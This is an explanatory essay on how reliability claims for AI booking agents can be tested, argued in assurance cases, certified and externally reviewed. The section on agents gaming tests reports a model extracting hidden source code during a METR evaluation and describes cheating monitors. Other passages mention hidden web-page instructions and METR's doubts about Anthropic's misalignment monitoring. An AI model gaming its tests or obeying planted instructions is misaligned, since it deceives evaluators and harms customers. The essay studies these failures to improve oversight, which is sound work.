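An agent with half the failure rate the limit allows would still fail the shortest test nearly four times in five. This tempts the company to adjust the prompt and retest until the agent passes. If the adjustments do nothing and the failure rate stays exactly at the limit, the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The company should therefore fix the length of the test and the number of permitted failures in advance, and report every attempt.

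The calculation also assumes that the test bookings are independent. Running 600 different trips five times each produces 3,000 results, but an agent that always fails on the same kinds of trip will get the same result all five times. For such an agent, the test provides only as much evidence as 600 bookings, enough to show a failure rate below one in 200.

Public benchmarks are usually too small for this purpose. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 airline tasks and 165 general ones, which was reasonable for comparing models. But even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below 11% with 26 tasks, or below 1.8% with 165.

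### Failures too rare to test for

The company set stricter limits for some failures. It would need 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the agent uses forbidden methods in at most one in 10,000 bookings, and 150,000 to show that severe failures occur in at most one in 50,000. Simulated bookings might make both feasible. But if the company relied on the agent alone to prevent runaway purchases, with a limit of one in 120 million bookings, it would need 360 million bookings without a failure, which would take 3,000 years at its present traffic.

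Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for software. Models that extrapolate from the improvement after each repair also need far too much testing.

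Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record says about the future. Someone with no strong opinion in advance should expect roughly an even chance that a system will repeat its failure-free run for an equally long period. For bookings, if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of m more successes after n successes is

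(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean tests, the agent has about a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000 bookings without a failure, and about a 23% chance of completing a month of 10,000 without one. Those odds are compatible with the company's limit of ten failures a month, but they would be far too low for an aircraft's flight controls.

The travel company can avoid the problem by showing instead that its spending cap fails no more than once in every 120 times it is needed. About 360 simulated runaway purchases without a failure would be enough to show this. Engineers can also read the cap's few lines of code, which they cannot do with a language model.

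### Accelerated testing and earlier evidence

Most random test bookings are easy cases. In accelerated testing, engineers concentrate on conditions where failures are more likely or more severe. Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Use-rate acceleration runs more tasks in the same time, for example thousands of simulated bookings in parallel. Input-data acceleration gives the system erroneous or hostile inputs, or an unusually high share of difficult cases. Environment acceleration introduces faults in the system's surroundings, such as a tool that returns its data in a new format.

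The saving can be large. Suppose the company's payment records show that one payment page in 200 stalls, and the company worries that the agent will then buy the ticket twice. In 3,000 ordinary tests it would see only about 15 stalled pages. Instead it stalls the page on purpose in 300 tests, and the agent never buys a second ticket. By the 3/p shortcut, the agent makes this mistake in at most 1% of stalls, so the rate per booking is at most

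1/200 × 1/100 = 1 in 20,000.

Ordinary testing would need 60,000 bookings to show the same thing.

This works only if the company knows how often pages stall and can imitate a real stall well. It also misses faults that nobody thought to introduce. Engineers who test electronic parts at high temperatures often have a physical model that converts hours of heat into years of normal use. Nobody has an equivalent for language models, so a test that puts hidden instructions on half of all web pages can reveal a weakness, but the company can't convert the result into failures per month without knowing how common such pages are. Pan and colleagues describe a more modest aim of seeing how performance degrades and checking that the system detects, contains and recovers from failures.

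Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of new tests needed. Suppose the previous version of the agent completed 4,000 test bookings without a failure, and the developers have since changed only the layout of the confirmation email. If the company counts each old booking as half a new one, it already has the equivalent of 2,000 clean tests and needs about 1,000 more. Bayesian statistics provides the method for combining old and new results, but the weight of one half is a judgement, and after a change of model it might reasonably be zero.

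Littlewood and Strigini thought that records of similar products and evidence of careful development could add some confidence, but not nearly enough to establish the failure rates that aviation requires. An engineer could conclude from a short test that a system fails once in a billion hours only if they were almost sure of it before the test began.

### Whether the test resembles real use

Even 3,000 clean bookings prove little if the test requests differ from those of real customers. The company's engineers might have written all the requests in full sentences with complete dates, whereas real customers write "home for thanksgiving, back sunday". NIST uses the term "construct validity" for whether a test accurately measures the intended concept. In its example, a benchmark measures accuracy at answering maths problems, but people cite it as evidence of mathematical reasoning. For the booking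 agent, the intended concept is correct purchases for this company's customers, but the engineers' requests test the agent on an easier task.

In August 2026 NIST released a draft method for designing tests around their purpose, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It produces a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment in which Events and Tools generate data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts that an organisation wants to measure. The draft builds an example assessment to illustrate the approach. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages, and the travel company might go through them as follows:

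1. **Articulate and organize.** The company states what it needs to learn: whether its own customers would get a wrong ticket more than once in 1,000 bookings.
2. **Define and construct.** It designs the assessment. One Event might be a set of simulated bookings with stalled payment pages, and one Tool a program that compares each ticket with the customer's request. The results could supply data on two Blocks, correct purchases and recovery from faults.
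3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the assessment on the version of the agent that it intends to release.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results can support. Suppose only 40 of the 3,000 test bookings were for three or more passengers, and the agent got all 40 right. For families, the company has shown a failure rate below about 7%, which is far from its limit.

A company is most likely to discover at the fourth stage that its good overall score doesn't apply to everyone. Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, would ask four questions before relying on any result: what the company was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test. He also reports that the draft warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can become unreliable once people make it a target. If a company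 tunes its agent until it passes a fixed set of bookings, the agent may be little better at booking other trips. According to Marks, NIST recommends several complementary methods, including real-world tests as well as benchmarks.

Marks presents the lack of a standard list of tests as a strength, since a hospital and a travel company need to learn different things. It is also a drawback for customers, because two travel companies can both follow the method even if one chooses much easier Events.

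NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a narrower draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, in which software runs the tasks and scores the answers. It recommends practices for defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, then running the evaluation, and finally analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which also puts the objective before the choice of test.

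NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, but says they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. That describes many deployers, including the travel company. Such an organisation risks picking a benchmark because it is available and adopting accuracy as the objective because the benchmark reports it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy is not a sufficient objective. The Princeton researchers were drawing on their own work on agent reliability, so they had an interest in the answer, but the example of the patchy and erratic agents, which have identical averages, supports their argument.

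Neither draft appears to be final. Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and comments on the TEVV-Athlon closed on 6 October. In early December, NIST's list of updates didn't include a final version of AI 800-2, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. A formal standard is further away. NIST's "zero draft" on testing and evaluation, an early text for standards bodies to develop, was still an outline in August.

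### Separating hard tasks from weak agents

NIST published its finished statistical guidance, AI 800-3, in February 2026. It addresses a confusion between two kinds of accuracy that affects almost every published score. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, whereas generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance on a wider population of similar questions. The travel company cares about generalized accuracy because its customers will book trips that are not in the test.

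The difference matters most for the error margin. Suppose a test has 100 trips and each agent attempts every trip five times. The patchy agent completes 90 trips every time and fails the other 10 every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 90% with practically no uncertainty, since another five attempts would give the same result. But another 100 trips might include 6 or 15 that it can't handle, so its generalized accuracy is 90% give or take about 6 percentage points. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing each attempt, whatever the trip, so all 500 attempts are informative and its margin is less than 3 points for both kinds of accuracy. Treating all 500 attempts as independent would give the patchy agent the erratic agent's margin, which is less than half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy.

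Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose generalized linear mixed models for such problems. A simple model of this kind gives each agent an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and relates them to the probability of success p by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The evaluator treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population, so how much they vary in difficulty affects how uncertain the estimate is for tasks outside the test.

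Suppose the agent's ability exceeds the difficulty of a simple return flight by 6.9 units, so that it fails about once in 1,000 such bookings. If a trip with several stops is 2.3 units more difficult, the odds of success are a tenth as high, and the agent fails about once in 100. If these harder trips make up 5% of the test, the overall failure rate is 1.45 per 1,000. If they make up 30% of real bookings, the same agent fails 3.7 times per 1,000. By estimating difficulty separately, the company can correct for the mix of trips instead of repeating the whole test.

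The estimates can also show how much of the variation in scores comes from the tasks, and they may expose bad tasks. If every strong agent fails a booking that weaker agents complete, evaluators should check the answer key. Keller and colleagues found that these models can quantify uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods, provided, Jamison adds, that evaluators specify them correctly. The simple version above assumes that, after accounting for overall ability, a task is equally difficult for every agent. Pan and colleagues warn that an apparent difference between agents may instead come from how particular agents interact with particular tasks. One agent may be good at long trips and bad at children's fares, and another the reverse, so a single ability score would mislead anyone choosing between them.

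### Faulty answer keys and faulty graders

A statistical model can't correct for a test that marks right answers as wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent that did everything correctly could therefore lose marks on nearly half of the airline tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the full set with their results on the 26 sound tasks. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks. Predictability improved almost as widely, and calibration improved most, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Safety scores improved for nearly all agents, while consistency and robustness did not reliably change. Anyone who used the full set would have underestimated most of these agents and might have tried to correct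 overconfidence that was partly due to errors in the test.

Even a much better answer key would be inadequate at the failure rates the travel company cares about. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a test of 3,000 bookings contains about 30 wrong answers, whereas an agent at the limit should make only three mistakes. The company would have to check every apparent failure by hand. That is feasible for about 33 bookings, but it would miss any booking where the answer key contains the same mistake as the agent, such as the wrong one of two airports, because that booking counts as a success.

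AI graders raise the same difficulty in another form. Evaluators use language models to judge agents' work because people can't read thousands of long records, and Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own safety scores. Suppose the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of correct bookings. The failure rate that it reports is

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

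If one booking in a thousand fails (p = 0.001), and the grader catches 90% of failures (s = 0.9) but wrongly flags 1% of good bookings (f = 0.01), the reported failure rate is about 1.1%. That is eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of the flagged bookings are fine. A grader that raises no false alarms but misses one failure in five is more dangerous, because its reports look clean. With that grader, the company would need about 3,750 bookings without a reported failure, instead of 3,000, to support the same claim.

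If employees review only the flagged bookings, they can only raise the agent's score, because they will correct false alarms but not find the failures the grader missed. To find those, they also have to read a random sample of the bookings that passed, and if one booking in 1,000 is a missed failure, even a sample of several hundred may contain none. Adding known failures to the test and counting how many the grader catches is a better method. The company should use an ordinary program for whatever it can grade, such as whether the name, date, airport and price on the ticket match the request, and keep the AI grader for questions like whether the agent misled the customer.

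### Agents that game the test

An agent can also get a good score by exploiting flaws in the test. The test copy of an airline's website might store the expected bookings in a file that the agent can open, or confirm a booking without checking for payment. An agent that uses either shortcut could get through all 3,000 bookings and still be unable to buy a ticket from a real airline.

Models do take such shortcuts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the hidden source code in METR's test. An agent that cheated in even 1% of its test bookings would be at 100 times the company's limit of one forbidden method in 10,000 bookings.

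Cheating is also difficult to detect. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. Its staff did not prompt any model to cheat. They used a language model to review the full reasoning and actions, and checked this monitor against examples that people had identified. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

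NIST searched older benchmark records in a similar way, with people confirming each successful case. In one category, "solution contamination", an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. NIST cautions that its figures show what the current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. The benchmarks also differed in which models they tested and how many attempts they included, so ranking models from these records would be unreliable.

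The travel company should count a gamed booking as a failure of the agent and also repair the test. Removing such bookings from the total would make the agent look more reliable, and counting them as successes would exaggerate its reliability even more. The company should also place some test orders on live websites with refundable fares, where the agent can get a valid ticket only by buying one. A few hundred of these orders can't establish a rate of one in 1,000, but they can reveal that thousands of simulated successes were not real.

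### When two agents share the same model

Because all this testing is expensive, a company may want to have a second agent check the first and combine two weaker test results into a stronger one. The company can multiply the two error rates only if the agents fail independently.

The general formula for two agents that each fail with probability p has an extra term. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

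P(both fail) = p^2 + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and no correlation, both agents fail on the same booking about once in 10,000 bookings. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 11 in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 50. The correlation term dominates because p^2 is so small, so the better the individual agents are, the more a slight correlation matters.

Agents built on the same model tended to fail together in the experiments that Pan and colleagues cite. They learned from the same data, so both may read "03/04" as 3 April. Using a different model for the checker would probably help, but it wouldn't guarantee independence, because some trips are hard for every agent. Suppose neither agent ever fails on 98% of trips, and each fails half the time, independently, on the other 2%. Each agent then fails on 1% of all trips, and both fail together on 0.5%, even if they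 share no code or training data.

Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to building safety-critical software by having separate teams write versions of a program and comparing their outputs. Engineers had hoped to reach very low failure rates this way, on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Confirming that assumption by experiment would take as much testing as confirming the low failure rate directly.

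The travel company therefore has to run both agents on the same bookings and count how often a wrong ticket gets past both. Pan and colleagues recommend such joint testing, or calculations that allow for dependence. Without evidence about dependence, the company can claim only that the pair fails no more often than the better agent alone, which is one in 100 bookings. To show a failure rate of one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 bookings in which no wrong ticket gets past both agents. It would probably gain more from a checker that uses different evidence, such as a program that asks the customer to confirm the date on a calendar and the airport on a map before the agent pays.

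## Assurance cases, audits and certificates

A customer can't repeat 3,000 test bookings, and the travel company has a stake in the result. Before she can depend on the tests, somebody has to explain how they support the company's claim, and somebody else has to check the explanation. The explanation can be an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Outsiders can check it through audits and certificates.

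Assurance cases come from dangerous industries. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a "safety case", an assurance case about safety, to the regulator. Each operator would have to argue why its own platform was safe enough, not just follow general rules. This approach suits AI agents because nobody has a complete list of rules for them.

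### A case for the booking agent

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. It states the system's function, operating envelope, definition of failure, metrics, evidence, monitoring and limits. They complete one for the self-driving cars tested in California, and it limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the records. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise, 14% at Pony AI and 2% at Waymo. Waymo's counts varied too much to rule out chance, so Pan and colleagues think the honest response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

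The travel company's main claim might be that at most one request in 1,000 leads to a wrong, duplicate or unauthorised ticket, and that a runaway purchase gets through at most once in 1,000 years. It could support this with four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the operating envelope, at most one request in 1,000 leads to a wrong ticket | 3,000 test bookings without a failure | Test requests resemble those of real customers |
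| The agent hands back requests outside the envelope | 300 requests for excluded trips, all handed back | The 300 requests cover the excluded trips that customers ask for |
| The spending cap fails at most once in 120 runaway purchases | 360 simulated runaway purchases, all stopped | The agent attempts one at most every eight years, and whatever misleads it does not disable the cap |
| The agent on sale is the version that the company tested | Release records | The AI company announces every change to its model |

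Each row looks reasonable, but together they don't support the main claim. By the 3/p shortcut, 300 clean tests show only that the agent wrongly books at most 1% of excluded trips. If 5% of all requests are for such trips, the evidence allows a failure rate of

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145,

or 1.45 wrong tickets per 1,000 requests. The true rate may be much lower, but the company hasn't shown that it is. It could test 3,000 excluded trips, or have an ordinary program reject them before the agent sees them, which would probably be cheaper.

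The weakest part of this case is the assumption in the top row, because the company has no evidence for it. Suppose a fifth of real customers write in shorthand, the engineers' test requests contain none, and the agent gets 1% of shorthand requests wrong. Its failure rate inside the envelope could then be 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0028, nearly three times the limit. Another 3,000 test requests without shorthand would not reveal this, but a random sample of real customer requests might. An auditor with only an hour should spend most of it on the column of assumptions.

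### York's method for machine-learning components

The University of York has developed a detailed method for writing such cases, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide reusable patterns of argument and a process for generating the evidence. Engineers work through six stages while they develop the component. Suppose the travel company trains a small model to read passport numbers from customers' photographs:

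1. The engineers start from a danger to the whole system, such as a ticket with the wrong passport number, and define the model's part in it.
2. They turn this into requirements for the model, for example at most one misread number in 10,000, including in photographs with glare.
3. They show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A collection without any photographs taken in poor light would fail here.
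4. They train the model and justify their choices.
5. They check the model against the requirements, using data that played no part in its development.
6. They install the model in the larger system and check that the earlier assumptions still hold there.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency brake for cars and reports that the stages produce 34 pieces of evidence. The brake's safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the argument and evidence supporting it. The brake is a demonstration system that runs in a simulator under a narrow set of conditions, so a product on real roads would need considerably more work.

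AMLAS suits the passport reader much better than the agent as a whole. As *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains, it covers offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment. A language model learns mostly from text without such labels, and only the AI company knows in detail what that text contained, so the travel company can't complete stages 3 and 4 for the agent. The safety requirements in AMLAS also always concern the model's performance and robustness, and a model that meets them all could still use a customer's card without permission.

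*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from York, addresses the wider system. It proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument for any AI system, including those built on general-purpose models. The argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, combines social and technical evidence, and keeps established principles, such as matching the effort to the risk. It also has to cover dangerous behaviour that emerges from a model's general abilities. The travel company would base its argument on the whole service, including the spending cap and the employees who handle refunds. This is more realistic than certifying a model it can't inspect, but it relies more on the company's own tests.

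### The risk of confirmation bias

Whoever writes an assurance case knows the conclusion before collecting the evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would prefer them to try to show that it is unsafe.

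The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet but had left more than 40% of the hazards it listed unresolved. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had generally assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying.

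Defenders of assurance cases recommend independent challenge. For the booking agent, this would mean a reviewer who has the raw test results, has no stake in the launch date, and can delay the launch. A nominally independent reviewer isn't enough. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave also criticised for failing to do that job properly.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, propose that an assurance case also list the reasons to doubt each claim, which they call "defeaters". Confidence in the claim grows as evidence removes them. Against the 3,000 clean bookings, the travel company might list three: the grader could miss the same errors as the agent, the trips could be too easy, and the agent could have found the answers on the test site. The company can investigate the first by planting known errors for the grader to find.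 If it can't settle one of the others, that doubt stays in the case.

This works badly if the company picks only doubts it can easily answer, so an outsider should write at least part of the list. The bias Leveson describes also occurs outside assurance cases. A company that publishes only a test score has chosen the test just as selectively, but gives readers no argument to check.

### What different certificates cover

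A certificate summarizes a long check in a document that a buyer can understand quickly. "Certified AI" can mean at least three things, depending on whether the certificate covers a company's procedures, a product's compliance with the law, or tests of an agent.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU conformity assessment | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A company's management system | A high-risk AI system | An agent, within a scope that its vendor chooses |
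| Who checks | A certification body | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an outside body | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor examines the controls |
| Who pays | The company | The provider | The vendor |
| How often | An audit each year, with a full renewal every three years | Before sale, and again after a substantial change | An audit each year, with tests at least every three months |
| What it does not show | How often the agent fails | In most cases, that any outsider checked the system | How often ordinary customers get a wrong ticket |

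ISO/IEC 42006 now governs the bodies that audit organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*). EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) describes the additions as meant to ensure that auditors understand problems such as data quality and transparency. A certification body also may not consult on a management system that it certifies.

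The audit has two stages, which the certification company LRQA describes in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. On the first visit, the auditor looks at records of internal audits and management reviews, among other things. Someone else at LRQA must review the report on that visit before the second can go ahead. On the second visit, the auditor confirms that the audited company follows its policies in practice, manages its processes effectively and has a systematic approach to improvement. An auditor could do all of this thoroughly without testing the agent on a task.

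EU conformity assessment examines the product more directly, but it usually involves no outside assessor. For a high-risk system such as credit scoring, the travel company would check its own quality management and technical documentation under Article 43 of the AI Act. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly handle some biometric systems and products that already require them, such as many medical devices. Their certificates last up to four years for the sensitive uses in Annex III and up to five for the regulated products in Annex I. National authorities can also investigate a system after it goes on sale.

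Self-assessment would be more informative if companies had detailed standards to assess themselves against. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing such standards, called harmonised standards, and in October 2025 they opened the first draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, for public comment. A finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute, because that standard serves a different purpose and doesn't create that presumption.

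AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is the only one of the three designed specifically for agents. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), publishes it. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, one of which is reliability. AIUC tests the agent against hostile scenarios, including hidden instructions and unsafe tool calls, and an accredited firm such as Schellman then audits the evidence. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide, estimates that the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks.

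For the travel company's business customers, these tests would be more useful than a review of its policies, but they are narrow. If AIUC tried 300 web pages with hidden instructions and the agent resisted them all, AIUC would have shown that fewer than about 1% of such attacks succeed, but learned very little about how often the agent mistakes 3 April for 4 March. The agent also makes about 30,000 bookings between quarterly tests.

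Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The travel company could certify the version of its agent that only drafts itineraries and advertise the certificate alongside the version that makes payments. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

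AIUC's several roles are a more serious concern. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Schellman says AIUC also helps clients fix gaps before it tests them. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

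AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money when a certified agent causes losses. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the risk they bear. If an agent's owner pays a premium of $100,000 and the agent is likely to cause $150,000 in claims, an insurer that bore the whole risk would expect to lose $50,000 by certifying it. A firm that only took a 10% commission would earn $10,000, at least until the insurer noticed the losses. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC as earning a commission on a partner insurer's policies, without bearing the full risk. The founders' argument is therefore sound in principle, but their reason to be strict is probably weaker than it first appears.

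### Whether certified companies perform better

ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent for good evidence on whether certified companies run more reliable AI systems, so the closest comparison is with older management standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. The evidence of better safety was weaker. Adopters were slightly more likely to report no injuries, but their total injury costs did not clearly change.

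Environmental standards offer a more direct test because researchers can measure pollution. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others. They tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner companies are more likely to seek certification, a problem for all such comparisons. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by contrast, King and Lenox found that members of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had neither outside audits nor penalties, which may explain the difference, although the studies covered different industries.

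The evidence about who pays the auditor is stronger because it comes from an experiment. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

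The company being examined pays in all three forms of AI certification, so the result is relevant to each of them, although it doesn't prove that AI auditors bias their reports. It suggests that travel companies could pay into a shared fund that assigns testers at random, and that a second team could repeat a few hundred of each tester's bookings. Repeating measurements should be easier for software than for a factory chimney, provided that both teams test the same version.

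### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies have also let outsiders examine their arguments without issuing any certificate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like an assurance case. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, makes eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not discovered. Four sub-claims support this, of which two use only the term "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely".

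Each of these findings adds much evidence only if it is independent of the others. If a model that hides its aims could produce all four, together they might be little stronger evidence than one. Anthropic lists limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is hard to count as an independent challenge because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

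METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the report's public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

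A reader who saw only the verdict would have missed most of this. An argument that rests on a model's limited capability weakens as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same. Similarly, an auditor might agree that the travel company's losses from wrong tickets are small, mainly because the agent can't spend more than $1,500 on a trip. Ten wrong tickets a month can then cost at most $15,000. If the company raises the limit to $10,000, they could cost $100,000, and the auditor's agreement no longer applies even though the agent is as accurate as before.

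The terms of a review also affect how much it proves. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

In November, METR published work based on much greater access than reviewers had in October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR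 had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster, but the redactions meant that readers had to take more on trust than in October.

In a review released in May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. This makes METR's later agreement somewhat more informative, because it shows that METR doesn't always accept Anthropic's conclusions.

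*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a deeper objection to auditing such claims, which is that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the investigators as well as the evidence, and notice any who were too friendly to the companies that gave them access. The objection applies much less to the booking agent, because "at most one wrong ticket in 1,000" is precise enough to check. The company could also publish most of its test results without helping a competitor build a better model.

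According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The audits will be annual from 2028. The requirement could cover the AI company that supplies the booking agent's model, but the travel company isn't a frontier developer, so nobody would have to audit the agent itself.

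## Limiting what a deployed agent may do

A $1,500 spending limit protects customers only if it still works when the agent makes a mistake. The travel company could write the limit into the agent's instructions, and the agent would usually follow them. But it might misread a price in a foreign currency, or follow hidden text on a hotel's web page, and spend $4,000. If a separate program rejects every charge above $1,500 before it reaches the payment service, the agent can't exceed the limit even if it makes either mistake.

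### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published detailed guidance on controls of this kind in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government launched the first version in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The current version dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

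The framework advises organisations that deploy agents to assess and limit the risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, how far it decides for itself. The travel company could restrict the action-space by letting the agent plan any itinerary but not pay for it, or restrict the autonomy by letting the agent pay only by following a fixed procedure.

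For riskier actions, IMDA prefers fixed rules in the surrounding system to prompt instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". It accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where a rule is hard to write. For example, a program can easily block a charge above $1,500 but can't easily recognise a misleading message to a customer.

The framework gives much less evidence of how well these controls work. Its case studies mostly describe companies' own systems, and few include failure rates. Dayos, a company that automates office software, reports that its agent handles 60% of its internal IT requests without an engineer, and that replacing the old system saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It doesn't report how often the agent gets a request wrong.

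### Instruction, identity and permission

The customer asks to be in London by noon on Tuesday and can spend $600. Before the agent shops, the company's software should turn her request into a structured record with the destination, latest arrival, maximum price, passenger, card and expiry time. Later checks need this record to compare with the purchase. The customer should also see it, because if a model fills it in and picks the wrong Tuesday, every later check will enforce the wrong date.

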